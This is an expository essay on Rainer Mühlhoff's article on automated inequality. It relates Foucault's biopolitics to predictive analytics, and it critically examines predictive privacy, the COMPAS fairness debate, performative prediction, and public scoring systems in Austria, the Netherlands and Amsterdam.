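# Rainer Mühlhoff's "Automatisierte Ungleichheit" and the biopolitical turn of digital capitalism

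## The article's argument and the ideas behind it

Companies and public authorities use software to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or a prisoner to reoffend, and then treat each person according to the estimate. In 2020 the German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff published "Automatisierte Ungleichheit" ("Automated Inequality"), an article on what this practice does to a society, in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* (volume 68, issue 6, pages 867–890). Its subtitle translates as "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in the Biopolitical Turn of Digital Capitalism". The argument is hard to follow without some understanding of both biopolitics, a concept of Michel Foucault's, and digital capitalism, a concept from more recent criticism of the internet economy.

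Mühlhoff first trained as a mathematician and wrote his 2008 diploma thesis on a problem in mathematical physics. He received his doctorate in philosophy in Berlin in 2016 with a study of power and affect that draws on Spinoza and Foucault. Since 2021 he has been professor of the ethics of artificial intelligence at the University of Osnabrück.

This account takes the article's claims from its abstract alone, which Mühlhoff published on his website in the notice *New paper on automated inequality in the context of Big Data*. The detail comes from his other works: the public lecture *Die Macht der Daten* ("The Power of Data", 2023), the book *The Ethics of AI* (2025), his papers on privacy, and the short essay *We Need to Think Data Protection Beyond Privacy* (March 2020). Most of these are later than the article, so they are evidence of how Mühlhoff has developed its themes, but only indirect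 evidence of how he presented them in 2020.

### The claims of the abstract

Mühlhoff gives the name "biopolitical turn of digital capitalism" to what results from the growing use of AI and data analytics in the public sector. Around that notion he makes five claims:

1. Automated decisions based on AI are moving from the relation between businesses and customers to the relation between governments and citizens.
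2. With this move a new form of governance arises, "algorithmic social selection", in which those who govern do so through automated decisions that sort people.
3. The ethics of AI is at an impasse over such large social and economic trends.
4. It should therefore take in social and political philosophy and work in close alliance with them.
5. Predictive analytics, the use of data about many people to estimate unknown or future facts about one person, is the test case, and it makes data-driven AI one of the main challenges for the ethics of AI.

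These claims need different kinds of support. One can check whether automated decisions are moving into government by looking at what public bodies buy and use. It is harder to establish that they bring a new form of governance. Tax offices, schools and welfare agencies used paper forms and tables of points to sort people long before machine learning, so the novelty must lie in how the sorting works. The call for an alliance with social philosophy also assumes that the impasse comes from a lack of social theory. Someone could agree that AI ethics has offered little on inequality but blame something else, such as weak law or the industry's influence over research.

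In the lecture, Mühlhoff complains that public debate about AI ethics keeps returning to the self-driving car that must choose whom to kill in an unavoidable accident, and to the robot that nurses the old. He thinks both distract from more urgent issues. Millions of people already deal every minute with search engines, news feeds, credit and insurance scores, hiring software and predictive policing, which get far less attention. He attributes this neglect to people's habits of thinking of AI as something still to come and picturing it inside a machine that stands in front of them and acts. A scoring system fits neither picture. It already runs out of sight in a data centre, and it affects which terms a bank offers or whether an applicant gets an interview.

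Mühlhoff's complaint that the debate looks only to the future is weaker now than when he gave the lecture in May 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Chatbots, which he listed among the media's favourite examples, have since come into everyday use. This does not affect his complaint that the debate overlooks scoring.

An epidemic is one of the clearest examples of what Foucault meant by "biopolitical", though the word may still seem odd for credit scores and hiring software. Mühlhoff was already using it about the pandemic in March 2020, some months before the article appeared. With Covid tracking apps expected soon, he warned that a rush to digitise after the pandemic would advance both algorithmic social selection and the "biopolitical shift" of digital capitalism.

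### Foucault's biopolitics

Foucault worked out the concept of biopolitics in 1976, in the lecture course *Society Must Be Defended* (1975–76) and in the last part of the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, published that November. Harcourt (2015), in *Introducing “Society Must Be Defended”*, lists biopolitics and security, population, race wars and racism as themes that Foucault announced in the course and took up in the book. The whole course was not published in French until 1997, so for twenty years most readers probably encountered biopolitics in the few pages at the end of the book.

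In those pages of *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault begins with an older kind of power, sovereign power, and the ruler's right over life and death. A king could send his subjects to war in his defence and put to death anyone who rose against him or broke his laws. The execution of a rebel is the plainest example of this power. Foucault points out that the right is lopsided, because the king could not give life and showed his power over it only by killing or choosing not to kill. It was a right "to take life or let live". Foucault links it to societies in which rulers governed mainly by taking taxes, goods, labour or blood from their subjects.

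In Foucault's account, Western societies developed another kind of power from the seventeenth century on, one that aims to increase and organize the forces under it. It took two forms. Discipline treats the individual body as a machine to be trained. In barracks, officers drilled recruits to make them both more useful and more docile, and schools and workshops did something similar. The regulation of populations came somewhat later. It treats the body as a member of a species and deals with births, deaths, health, life expectancy, and whatever makes these vary. An administration regulates a population when it draws up mortality tables, finds that the figure for one district is too high, and changes the housing there, all of which it can do without knowing any resident's name. Foucault calls discipline an "anatomo-politics of the human body" and regulation a "biopolitics of the population",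 and he calls the two together "bio-power".

Drawing on the lectures, the sociologist Thomas Lemke writes in *The Government of Living Beings* that sovereign power takes life or lets live, while biopower fosters life or disallows it to the point of death. He adds that biopower deals with living beings and no longer with legal subjects. A legal subject has rights and duties and either keeps the law or breaks it, whereas a living being has an age, a state of health and a chance of falling ill. An official can act on all of these without asking whether the person has done anything wrong.

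The newer power is still violent. Foucault says that wars were never so bloody as after 1800, because governments now waged them for the survival of a whole population. He thinks that executions grew rarer for the same reason. A state whose business was to sustain life could hardly justify killing by the enormity of a crime, and had to appeal instead to the criminal's incorrigibility and the safety of society. Calling a criminal incorrigible is a judgement about what that person will do in future. Mühlhoff notes that courts in many US states now consult predictive models for this kind of judgement when they decide on parole or easier conditions of imprisonment.

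Foucault's distinction between law and norm is the part of his work closest to the theme of automated inequality. A law forbids certain acts and threatens those who commit them. This is of little use to those who manage life, because they need to know where each person stands in relation to everybody else, and so they have to "qualify, measure, appraise, and hierarchize". For example, a person with a low credit score has broken no law but still pays more for a loan. Foucault also held that discipline and regulation worked as factors of segregation and social hierarchy, and helped to maintain relations of domination. On this reading, inequality is part of the ordinary working of biopolitics, so removing the errors from a scoring model would probably not eliminate it.

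Mühlhoff's concept doesn't fit Foucault's exactly. Foucault's regulator works on averages, lowering a district's death rate regardless of which individuals survive. Predictive analytics also starts from a population, but its purpose is to decide what to do with a particular applicant or prisoner. In the lecture, Mühlhoff says that predictive systems treat each of us individually, which he explains as "differently", but that their aim is to sort and administer large numbers of people. That looks like both discipline and regulation. Foucault might not have objected, since he regarded these as two poles with many links between them. He thought the two had come together in the nineteenth century in concrete arrangements, and that the control of sexuality was one of the most important.

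It is harder to see why the turn should be "biopolitical" only when the state comes in. Foucault says that very diverse institutions used these techniques, including the family, the army, schools, the police and individual medicine. By that standard, a company that scores its customers already practises something like biopolitics, and government involvement would extend the practice without changing its nature. Mühlhoff needs a reason to think it does more. One possible reason is that public authorities are responsible for the concerns Foucault lists, such as public health, housing and migration, and that a citizen cannot change states as easily as a customer changes banks.

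### Digital capitalism and surveillance capitalism

Foucault tied bio-power closely to the economy. He argued that industrial capitalism would have been impossible without "the controlled insertion of bodies into the machinery of production" and some fit between population growth and the needs of production. It required people who were numerous, capable and healthy, but still easy to govern. Mühlhoff applies the concept to digital capitalism, which has different needs.

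Digital capitalism is an economy in which firms profit from collecting and analysing data about their users. Mühlhoff did not coin the term and does not define it in the abstract. *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self* (Gamez, 2023), another study in Foucault's manner, adopts it from earlier writers as a name for the "datafied present". In the lecture, Mühlhoff explains how firms make this profit. The provider of a free service usually runs two businesses. At the front end, it offers users a useful service, such as a search engine or a map, at no charge. At the back end, paying customers buy access to predictions about those users, such as which advertisement someone is most likely to click on in their current mood, or how risky they would be as a policyholder. In many of these markets, platforms auction the predictions to the highest bidder. Mühlhoff holds that companies earn more this way than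 they would by charging a fee for the service.

Mühlhoff's list of back-end markets includes credit and insurance scoring, the selection of job applicants and students, individual pricing and advertising. It also includes the protection of minors, the police and the courts, so he sees public authorities as already among the customers for prediction, alongside banks and insurers. The list doesn't show how much these authorities buy, but it identifies a way for a commercial technique to pass into government.

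Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business and technology, calls much of this by a better-known name, "surveillance capitalism". As Mühlhoff summarises her, she means a form of capital accumulation that has arisen in the last ten to twenty years and rests on exploiting data from people's use of the internet. Firms design their services to record as much as possible about people's behaviour, preferences, whereabouts, contacts, messages and searches. Even car makers come to regard their vehicles as probes on wheels that measure the world and the people in it. Mühlhoff counts Zuboff among the great critical theorists of the field and builds on her account.

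Still, digital capitalism is a broader term than surveillance capitalism, which means making money from records of what people do. Of the other ways of making money that digital capitalism includes, unpaid work interests Mühlhoff most. His favourite example is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, released with colleagues in 2003. The game showed the same picture to two strangers who could not communicate, and both scored points when they typed the same word. A word they agreed on was very probably a good description of the picture. In four months, almost 14,000 unpaid players produced about 1.3 million labels for some 290,000 images. Google bought the game in 2006 and used it to index its image search.

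The makers told the players that the labels would train image recognition, so it would be a stretch to call the game surveillance. The players were working, and the game made the work pleasant enough that they did it for free. In other cases, work and surveillance are hard to separate. Google's search engine records which result a user clicks, how far down she scrolled to find it, and whether she came back to try another. Google uses these reactions to keep its rankings up to date, so every search contributes a little to the next person's results. A platform owner has to fit people's judgements and reactions into a computing network, much as Foucault's factory owner had to fit bodies into the machinery of production, and here too the arrangement works best if people take part willingly.

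Mühlhoff also thinks the word "surveillance" is misleading because it suggests that someone is watching a particular person. He argues that a firm with data on very many people is no longer interested in any one of them and has no need to spy on or stalk anybody. It wants to sort and manage large numbers of people by the patterns in their data, which is a reason to turn to Foucault's idea of a population. This also makes it harder to keep a secret, because a firm can use a few harmless traces of a person to infer what they haven't disclosed, provided it knows enough about others who leave similar traces.

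## How predictive models sort people

In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff explains how a firm infers what someone has not disclosed. His example is sexual orientation on a social media platform. All users leave behavioural data, such as likes, posts and group memberships, which he calls "auxiliary data". A few per cent also state their sexual orientation in their profiles. On a platform with billions of users, that is tens of millions of people for whom the company has both kinds of data. It trains a model on their data until the model can infer sexual orientation from behaviour fairly well. Then it runs the model on everybody else, including people who left that field blank on purpose.

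Mühlhoff deliberately leaves the algorithm out of this description. He counts both a simple regression and a neural network as predictive models, because he cares about the inputs, the outputs and how people use the outputs.

In the best-known early demonstration, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used data from over 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, detailed demographic profiles and the results of psychological tests. From the Likes they predicted sexual orientation, ethnicity, religious and political views, drug use and whether a person's parents had separated. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later article on computing in psychology, reports that they were right in more than 80% of cases for sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes. Their predictions of personality were less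 accurate, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with the test results. Income is about as hard to predict. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans and reached a correlation of at most 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in income.

Even at 80% accuracy, a model can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. Suppose that one user in twenty has some illness, and that a model is right about 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. Among 1,000 users, it flags 40 of the 50 who are ill and 190 of the 950 who are well, so more than four in five people on the resulting list are well. The list is still useful to an advertiser, because it contains far more ill people than a random list of the same size would, but it could harm a healthy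 person on it if their insurer buys it.

Language models have since made this kind of inference much cheaper. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave existing models the text of real Reddit profiles and asked for the writer's location, income, sex and other attributes. The models' first guess was right in up to 85% of cases, at a hundredth of the cost and in a 240th of the time that people needed. This weakens Mühlhoff's claim that typically only big-data companies can make such predictions. Someone must first train the language model on other people's text, but its users then need neither a platform nor a dataset of sensitive information that people have disclosed.

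A platform can also gather sensitive information that nobody has stated. In Mühlhoff's example, researchers advertise on social media for people with type 2 diabetes to join a clinical trial. The platform records who pauses at the advertisement, who clicks and who signs up, and feeds these reactions back into its targeting model. The longer the campaign runs, the better the model recognises people who probably have diabetes, and the platform keeps the model afterwards. Mühlhoff points to an American team that recruited cannabis users through Facebook advertisements, whose targeting was poor at first but improved steeply within days. He thinks it safe to assume that platforms will reuse such models for insurance, credit or hiring. This could happen without any ill will from the researchers, who may work at a public hospital.

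### Predictive privacy

A predictive model can expose someone who does not appear in its training data. This differs from what most people think of as a breach of privacy, in which a hacker or a spy gets at information that someone had locked away. It also differs from re-identifying people in anonymized data, a subtler attack that became known in the 1990s, when Massachusetts released the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives for research, with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the file with the voter register and found the records of the governor, William Weld. She could do this only because his records were in the file.

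Mühlhoff therefore proposes a concept of "predictive privacy". Someone violates it by predicting personal information about an individual or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction need not be correct, since an applicant rejected over a predicted illness loses the job whether or not she is ill. The condition about unequal treatment is meant to exclude the guesses people privately make about one another every day.

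This definition protects individuals, but they cannot secure that protection by controlling their own data, because the person who consents to the use of data is usually not the person harmed by it. Mühlhoff compares the data to exhaust fumes, which also harm others more than the driver. He argues that the comparison fails in one respect, because the air gets roughly twice as good if half the drivers stop driving, whereas the half of users who stay on a platform are often still enough to train a model that works on everyone. He therefore adds a second definition, in which predictive privacy is a level of protection that the whole community has against the predictive capacities of large data processors.

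Regulators should therefore step in before anyone applies a model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover anonymised data, and Mühlhoff argues that a trained model will often count as anonymous too. For example, psychiatrists might train a model to recognise depression from recordings of their patients' voices, and a company that screens job interviews might then legally acquire it. Patients who had volunteered to improve diagnosis would have helped employers reject people like themselves. Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose limiting both the training and the later use of a model to the purposes for which the patients gave their data. He doesn't want to ban medical prediction, which patients may have good reason to choose.

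### The prediction gap

A predictive model usually outputs probabilities rather than a definite answer. In Mühlhoff's example, a model for predicting criminal recidivism gives a defendant a probability of 0.65 of reoffending and 0.35 of not reoffending. The court must still decide whether to release him. If it takes the more likely outcome and treats him as though he were certain to reoffend, it crosses what Mühlhoff calls the "prediction gap", moving from a probability based on data about many people to a definite decision about one person.

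If the score is accurate on average, about 650 of every 1,000 people who receive it would reoffend and 350 would not. A court that detains all 1,000 detains about 350 people to prevent offences they would not have committed. It cannot tell which 350, because the model gave all of them the same score. A better model might divide the group further, but unless it predicted perfectly, it would still misclassify some people.

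Mühlhoff sees a more fundamental wrong than the number of errors. The court denies each of the 1,000 people the possibility of being an exception, although whether they reoffend is up to them. He connects this with two ways of understanding probability. On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over endless repetitions, so we can't conclude anything definite about Tina, who smokes, from the cancer rate among smokers. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, and one can ask how much it would be rational to bet that Tina will get cancer. He sees machine learning as part of a cultural shift towards betting. Machine learning fits the Bayesian view rather loosely, though, because engineers commonly judge a model by its error rate on a large set of test cases, which is a frequency.

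The gap also arises when someone acts on the less likely outcome. In another of his examples, a model gives Erin, a job applicant, a 20% chance of substance abuse, and the employer does not invite her to an interview because a bad hire would be expensive. He need not believe that Erin takes drugs, just as someone who carries an umbrella at a 30% chance of rain need not believe that it will rain. A defender of scoring can say that nobody here has mistaken a probability for a certainty, and that every decision under uncertainty has this form. Releasing the 1,000 defendants would also be a bet, and about 650 of them would reoffend.

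This reply seems right about the logic, but it doesn't answer the moral complaint. Carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast harms no one, whereas Erin is disadvantaged because of what other people with similar data have done. Mühlhoff draws here on the philosopher Rima Basu, who argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, and that it is objectionable to regard a person as an object whose behaviour is to be predicted. How far one agrees with Basu probably depends on the stakes, since many people would feel wronged by a prison sentence based on such a prediction, but few by a film recommendation.

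### What an accurate score would still do

Businesses buy predictive models in order to treat people differently. For Mühlhoff this is why one cannot regard sorting as a defect of such a model. He makes the point with an insurer that replaces its old way of assessing applicants with a new model. For each applicant *i*, let A be 1 if the new model accepts the person and 0 if it rejects them, let B be the same for the old procedure, and let V be the profit or loss that the person would bring as a customer. The insurer's gain from the new model is the sum over all applicants:

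ΔP = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) · Vᵢ

This sum does not measure whether the insurer has treated any particular applicant fairly, and an insurer that maximises it will correct a bias only if the correction is profitable. Because the old decisions are fixed, subtracting them changes the size of the gain but not which model is best. The best model is always the one that picks the most profitable customers, so the formula does not support Mühlhoff's claim that a bias shared by the old and new procedures carries no penalty. A more likely reason for old biases to survive is that a firm seldom learns how the people it turned away would have done, a practical problem he raises in connection with hiring.

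His main example of bias is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software rates them from 1 to 10. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica tested the score on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years and counted every score above 4 ("medium" or "high") as a prediction of reoffending.

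| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

A black defendant who did not reoffend was thus almost twice as likely as a white one to have a medium or high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) traced a mistake in the data to the handling of screening dates. The mistake had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A harder problem is that the data record arrests rather than offences. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, both the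 score and the test of its accuracy will reflect that.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded by pointing to the last row of the table. In both groups, about six in ten defendants who received a medium or high score went on to reoffend, so the score meant nearly the same for each. Statisticians call this predictive parity. A judge has good reason to want it, because without it the same score would be a reason to treat defendants differently depending on their race.

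Both sides had their figures right, and no adjustment of the score could have satisfied both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved it with a short equation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of those flagged as risky who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

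The equation follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of the group's reoffenders. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags rises with the number of reoffenders. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, and a group with a higher base rate has fewer such people. Suppose a flag is right 60% of the time in both groups and the score misses 35% of reoffenders in both. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rate is 45% for black defendants and 28% for white ones.

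Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions were that a given score correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true.

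Mühlhoff calls the uneven errors a "second-degree bias" and doubts that engineers can remove even these. To correct a model, they need to learn when it was wrong. A new arrest can reveal that a court was wrong to release someone, but nothing comparable reveals that it was wrong to keep someone in prison. Mistakes that harm black defendants are therefore harder to detect. The argument is good, but it applies only to the extent that courts follow the score. ProPublica could count 1,282 false positives because many people with medium or high scores were free. For the same reason, a false positive in its table does not by itself mean that someone was wrongly imprisoned, though Mühlhoff writes as if it did.

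Mühlhoff uses "first-degree bias" for the fact that COMPAS gives black defendants higher scores on average. Race is not an input, but poverty, unemployment, a poor education and experiences of discrimination all raise the risk of reoffending, and in the United States they correlate with race. Even a perfectly accurate score would reproduce this pattern. Mühlhoff considers that sufficient reason to abolish the system. Someone could accept his description but doubt this conclusion, because a higher score need not lead to a harsher sentence. Chouldechova mentions another instrument, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment of the American federal courts, which is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may be closer to a benefit. But her calculation of unequal harm covers only policies that penalize high scores.

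### Predictions that change the outcome

The way a court, bank or school uses a score can also affect whether the prediction comes true. Mühlhoff calls this the "performative effect". Institutions that treat people differently because of a predicted attribute help to create the differences that the model is meant to detect. If the police send more patrols to a district that a model has marked as dangerous, they will record more minor offences there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. A lender that charges more to borrowers rated as risky makes it harder for them to repay.

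Researchers in machine learning study the same loop under the name "performative prediction". It occurs only when someone acts on a forecast, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of this work, goes too far in holding that it occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. But the effect is common enough to undermine the usual test of a model, which is to compare its predictions with what happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always find predictions that are well calibrated even though they influence the outcome, meaning that the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The same paper adds that such predictions are not always desirable. So Northpointe's defence, that a given COMPAS score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups, cannot show that the score did not affect those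 rates. If a high score leads to a defendant's detention and he loses his job as a result, he may become more likely to reoffend, which would make the score look more accurate.

The same research also contains evidence against Mühlhoff's wider conclusion that AI "inherently produces and stabilises" injustice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend more on helping them. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the prediction turns out wrong, as the schools intended. Economists have worried about self-defeating forecasts since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can negate itself. Whether a prediction defeats or fulfils itself seems to depend on whether a bad score brings help or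 a penalty. Mühlhoff could answer that businesses have little reason to help people they expect to lose money on, which is plausible for lenders and insurers. But then the harm comes from the purpose the prediction is used for, and "inherently" is too strong. Proofs and examples of this kind cannot show how large the effect is in courts or credit markets.

### The comparison with human judgement

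Officials who don't use software also judge people by group patterns. A judge who is lenient with a 50-year-old first offender and strict with a 20-year-old man relies on how people like them usually behave, and her predictions may be less accurate than a model's. If so, giving up the model would lead to more errors without reducing the sorting.

COMPAS is not very accurate. Based on ProPublica's counts, it classified about 65% of defendants correctly, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%. Judges could do better, but it is hard to find out whether they do. A judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released, so her errors are hidden in the same way as the model's.

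If the model is in fact more accurate, several of the arguments above no longer count against machines in particular. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the conflict between fairness criteria arises just as much when human decision-makers assign the risk scores. A judge also crosses the prediction gap every time she decides on bail, and Basu's complaint applies to anyone who reasons statistically about a person. Mühlhoff contrasts the employer who bets on Erin with one who builds a committed relationship with her and helps to shape her outlook. This contrast idealizes recruitment, especially in low-wage work, where he says hiring software is most common and where many people apply for each job.

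The argument from predictive privacy is stronger. Large data processors can infer a diagnosis from a stranger's likes, and can do so for a whole population overnight. No official could do this, and Mühlhoff's second definition addresses exactly this capacity. He also stresses that a company can copy one model into many areas of life. Human prejudice varies from person to person, which gives its victims some chance of escape. If ten employers each had an even chance of rejecting Erin for their own bad reasons, independently of one another, the probability that all ten would reject her is less than one in a thousand. If all ten rely on the same purchased score, and it has an even chance of being wrong about her, the probability is one in two. A model could be more accurate than any of the ten employers and still leave more people rejected by all of them.

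## From companies to the state: the biopolitical turn

The most obvious change when a government does the sorting is that people can't go elsewhere. If ten employers reject Erin because of the same score, she can still look for an eleventh that doesn't use it, but someone who needs welfare can apply only to the office responsible for them. This gives some support to Mühlhoff's claim in *Automatisierte Ungleichheit* (2020) that automated decisions bring a new form of governance when they move from customers to citizens.

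Public authorities can also do more harm than companies. A company can refuse a loan or charge more for insurance, but a public authority can stop a family's income, refuse a visa or keep someone in prison. In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff describes welfare offices, schools, courts and security services that treat people differently depending on the "buckets" a prediction has put them in. He expects this to divide societies into "virtual strata", layers of people with unequal access to money, information and opportunities. Such a layer need not match a class or an ethnic group, and the people in it may not know it exists. The book came out five years after the article, but the passage gives some idea of what "algorithmic social selection" would do to a society.

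A government's score may be easier for citizens to challenge than a bank's score is for customers, provided that they find out about it and have the means to challenge it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that treats people badly and staying to protest. Citizens can rarely leave, but they can appeal, go to court and vote, and a public authority usually has to give reasons and respect fundamental rights. Customers can't always leave either, since every lender may consult the same credit bureau.

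### The essay of March 2020

Mühlhoff's warning about algorithmic social selection after the pandemic comes from his essay on data protection, dated 31 March 2020. It appeared in German on Netzpolitik.org, a digital rights news site, and in English on Medium. Public debate at the time focused on whether tracking apps would respect privacy, and Mühlhoff objected that data protection is about more than privacy.

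The German tracing app shows why one might separate the two issues. In April 2020 the government dropped its plan to store contacts centrally and adopted a design, backed by Apple and Google, that kept them on each person's phone. This clearly improved privacy, but it also meant that two companies had largely set the technical limits on how a health ministry could trace an epidemic. The app is poor evidence for algorithmic social selection, however, because it did not sort people on the state's behalf. It warned users of a risky contact and let them decide what to do.

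### Three public systems

Public systems in Austria, the Netherlands as a whole and the city of Amsterdam are a fair test of the article's thesis because outsiders have documented them well. The abstract names no public system, and nothing in it indicates that Mühlhoff had these in mind.

The Austrian public employment service (AMS) announced in 2018 that it would score job seekers by their chances of finding work. A private research company, Synthesis Forschung, built the model from the AMS's own records and social insurance data. Its inputs included age, sex, citizenship, education, health, care duties, previous employment and the state of the local labour market. The model put people with at least a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months in a high group, those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years in a low group, and everybody else in a middle group.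 The AMS meant to concentrate expensive help such as training on the middle group and to send the low group to cheaper counselling elsewhere. Caseworkers could change the classification.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) reproduces a version that the company had published. It subtracted 0.14 for being a woman, 0.70 for being 50 or older and 0.67 for a health impairment. It also subtracted 0.15 for care duties, but only for women. The starting value was 0.10, which gives a man under 30 in the reference group a probability of 52%. A woman over 50 who is otherwise the same gets 32%, or 29% if she also cares for someone. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, replied that the weights described discrimination by employers and did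 not add to it. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but whether it excuses the system depends on what the score is used for, since a low chance of work could also be a reason to spend more on someone.

The AMS planned to use the system nationwide from January 2021, in a country that had about 300,000 registered unemployed people on average in 2019. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited this because the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis. A court lifted the prohibition that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023. It relied on a ruling that the EU's Court of Justice had given two weeks earlier on the German credit bureau Schufa. Under that ruling, producing a score already counts as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. This supports Mühlhoff's use of the term "automated decisions"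 in his abstract, even though an official usually has the last word.

The Dutch tax authority did far more damage. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials were not told why an application had scored high. The authority often stopped payments while it investigated. It then demanded back the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over faults as small as a missing signature. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, partly for its discriminatory use of nationality.

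It is unclear how many of these parents the model had flagged. Officials also pursued all the customers of particular childcare agencies without needing a score. The demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the benefits law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Under a milder rule, a high score would have led to an unpleasant letter and a small debt. So the case is strong evidence of the harm a state can do to people it has sorted, but weaker evidence that prediction caused that harm.

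Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications to decide which ones officials should investigate. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier applications, and left out nationality, sex and age. *MIT Technology Review*, with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The city's team reweighted the training data, which removed most of the difference. When the team tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often this time. It also flagged more people for investigation than officials did, without finding more cases that deserved one. The city abandoned the model that November.

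Smart Check supports Mühlhoff's doubt that engineers can repair such systems, since Amsterdam was careful and failed anyway. The city government also tested the model and abandoned it when the results were bad. A company might have done the same, but it would have had less reason to care whom the errors harmed, and it could have kept both the test and the failure secret.

### How much of this is digital capitalism

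None of these systems is known to have used data from a social media platform or a search engine. The Austrian and Dutch authorities relied on information from people's applications and on records that other public bodies already held. Synthesis Forschung was a commercial supplier, but research firms like it do not make their money from users' data. In these examples, then, states used their own records, and the word "turn" suggests a closer connection to digital capitalism than these cases show.

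Sales of commercial software to the police and the courts are better evidence for the connection. The data companies that Mühlhoff describes typically sell these authorities access to a model but keep the model secret, so an authority that buys predictions this way may be unable to explain them to the people affected. COMPAS is also a commercial product with undisclosed weights. The police in the German state of Hesse have used software from the American company Palantir since 2017 to search and connect their databases, although its main purpose is to find links between people, not to score them. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the state's rules for this kind of analysis as too broad.

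The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks had examined the same subject in *Automating Inequality* (2018), whose title is almost the same as Mühlhoff's. She describes three systems for governing the poor. In 2006 Indiana agreed to pay a group of companies led by IBM more than a billion dollars to automate its welfare applications. From 2006 to 2008 the state denied over a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before automation, often because the system recorded a missing document as a failure to cooperate. In Los Angeles, homeless people answered a questionnaire used to rank them for housing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model used public records to score reports of child neglect from 1 to 20.

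Mühlhoff's phrase joins commercial involvement with prediction, but her cases separate them. Indiana had a large commercial contract, but its system applied eligibility rules and made no predictions. Allegheny County had a predictive model, but university researchers built it, and it used the county's own files. Those files mostly record people who have used public services. A family that pays for private therapy or a nanny rarely appears in them, so the county knew most about the poor. This inequality comes from public records rather than platforms, and could easily be overlooked in a theory that begins with likes and clicks.

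One could defend the phrase in a looser sense, as describing a way of reasoning that moves from business to government. The AMS wanted to spend its money where it expected the greatest return in employment, so it planned to do less for people who would manage alone and for people it thought it could hardly help. A lender reasons similarly about its customers. This reading is plausible, but public managers were borrowing such ideas from business in the 1980s, long before platforms existed. The turn would then be real but older than digital capitalism, and scoring software would make it cheaper to carry out.

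### Sorting before computers

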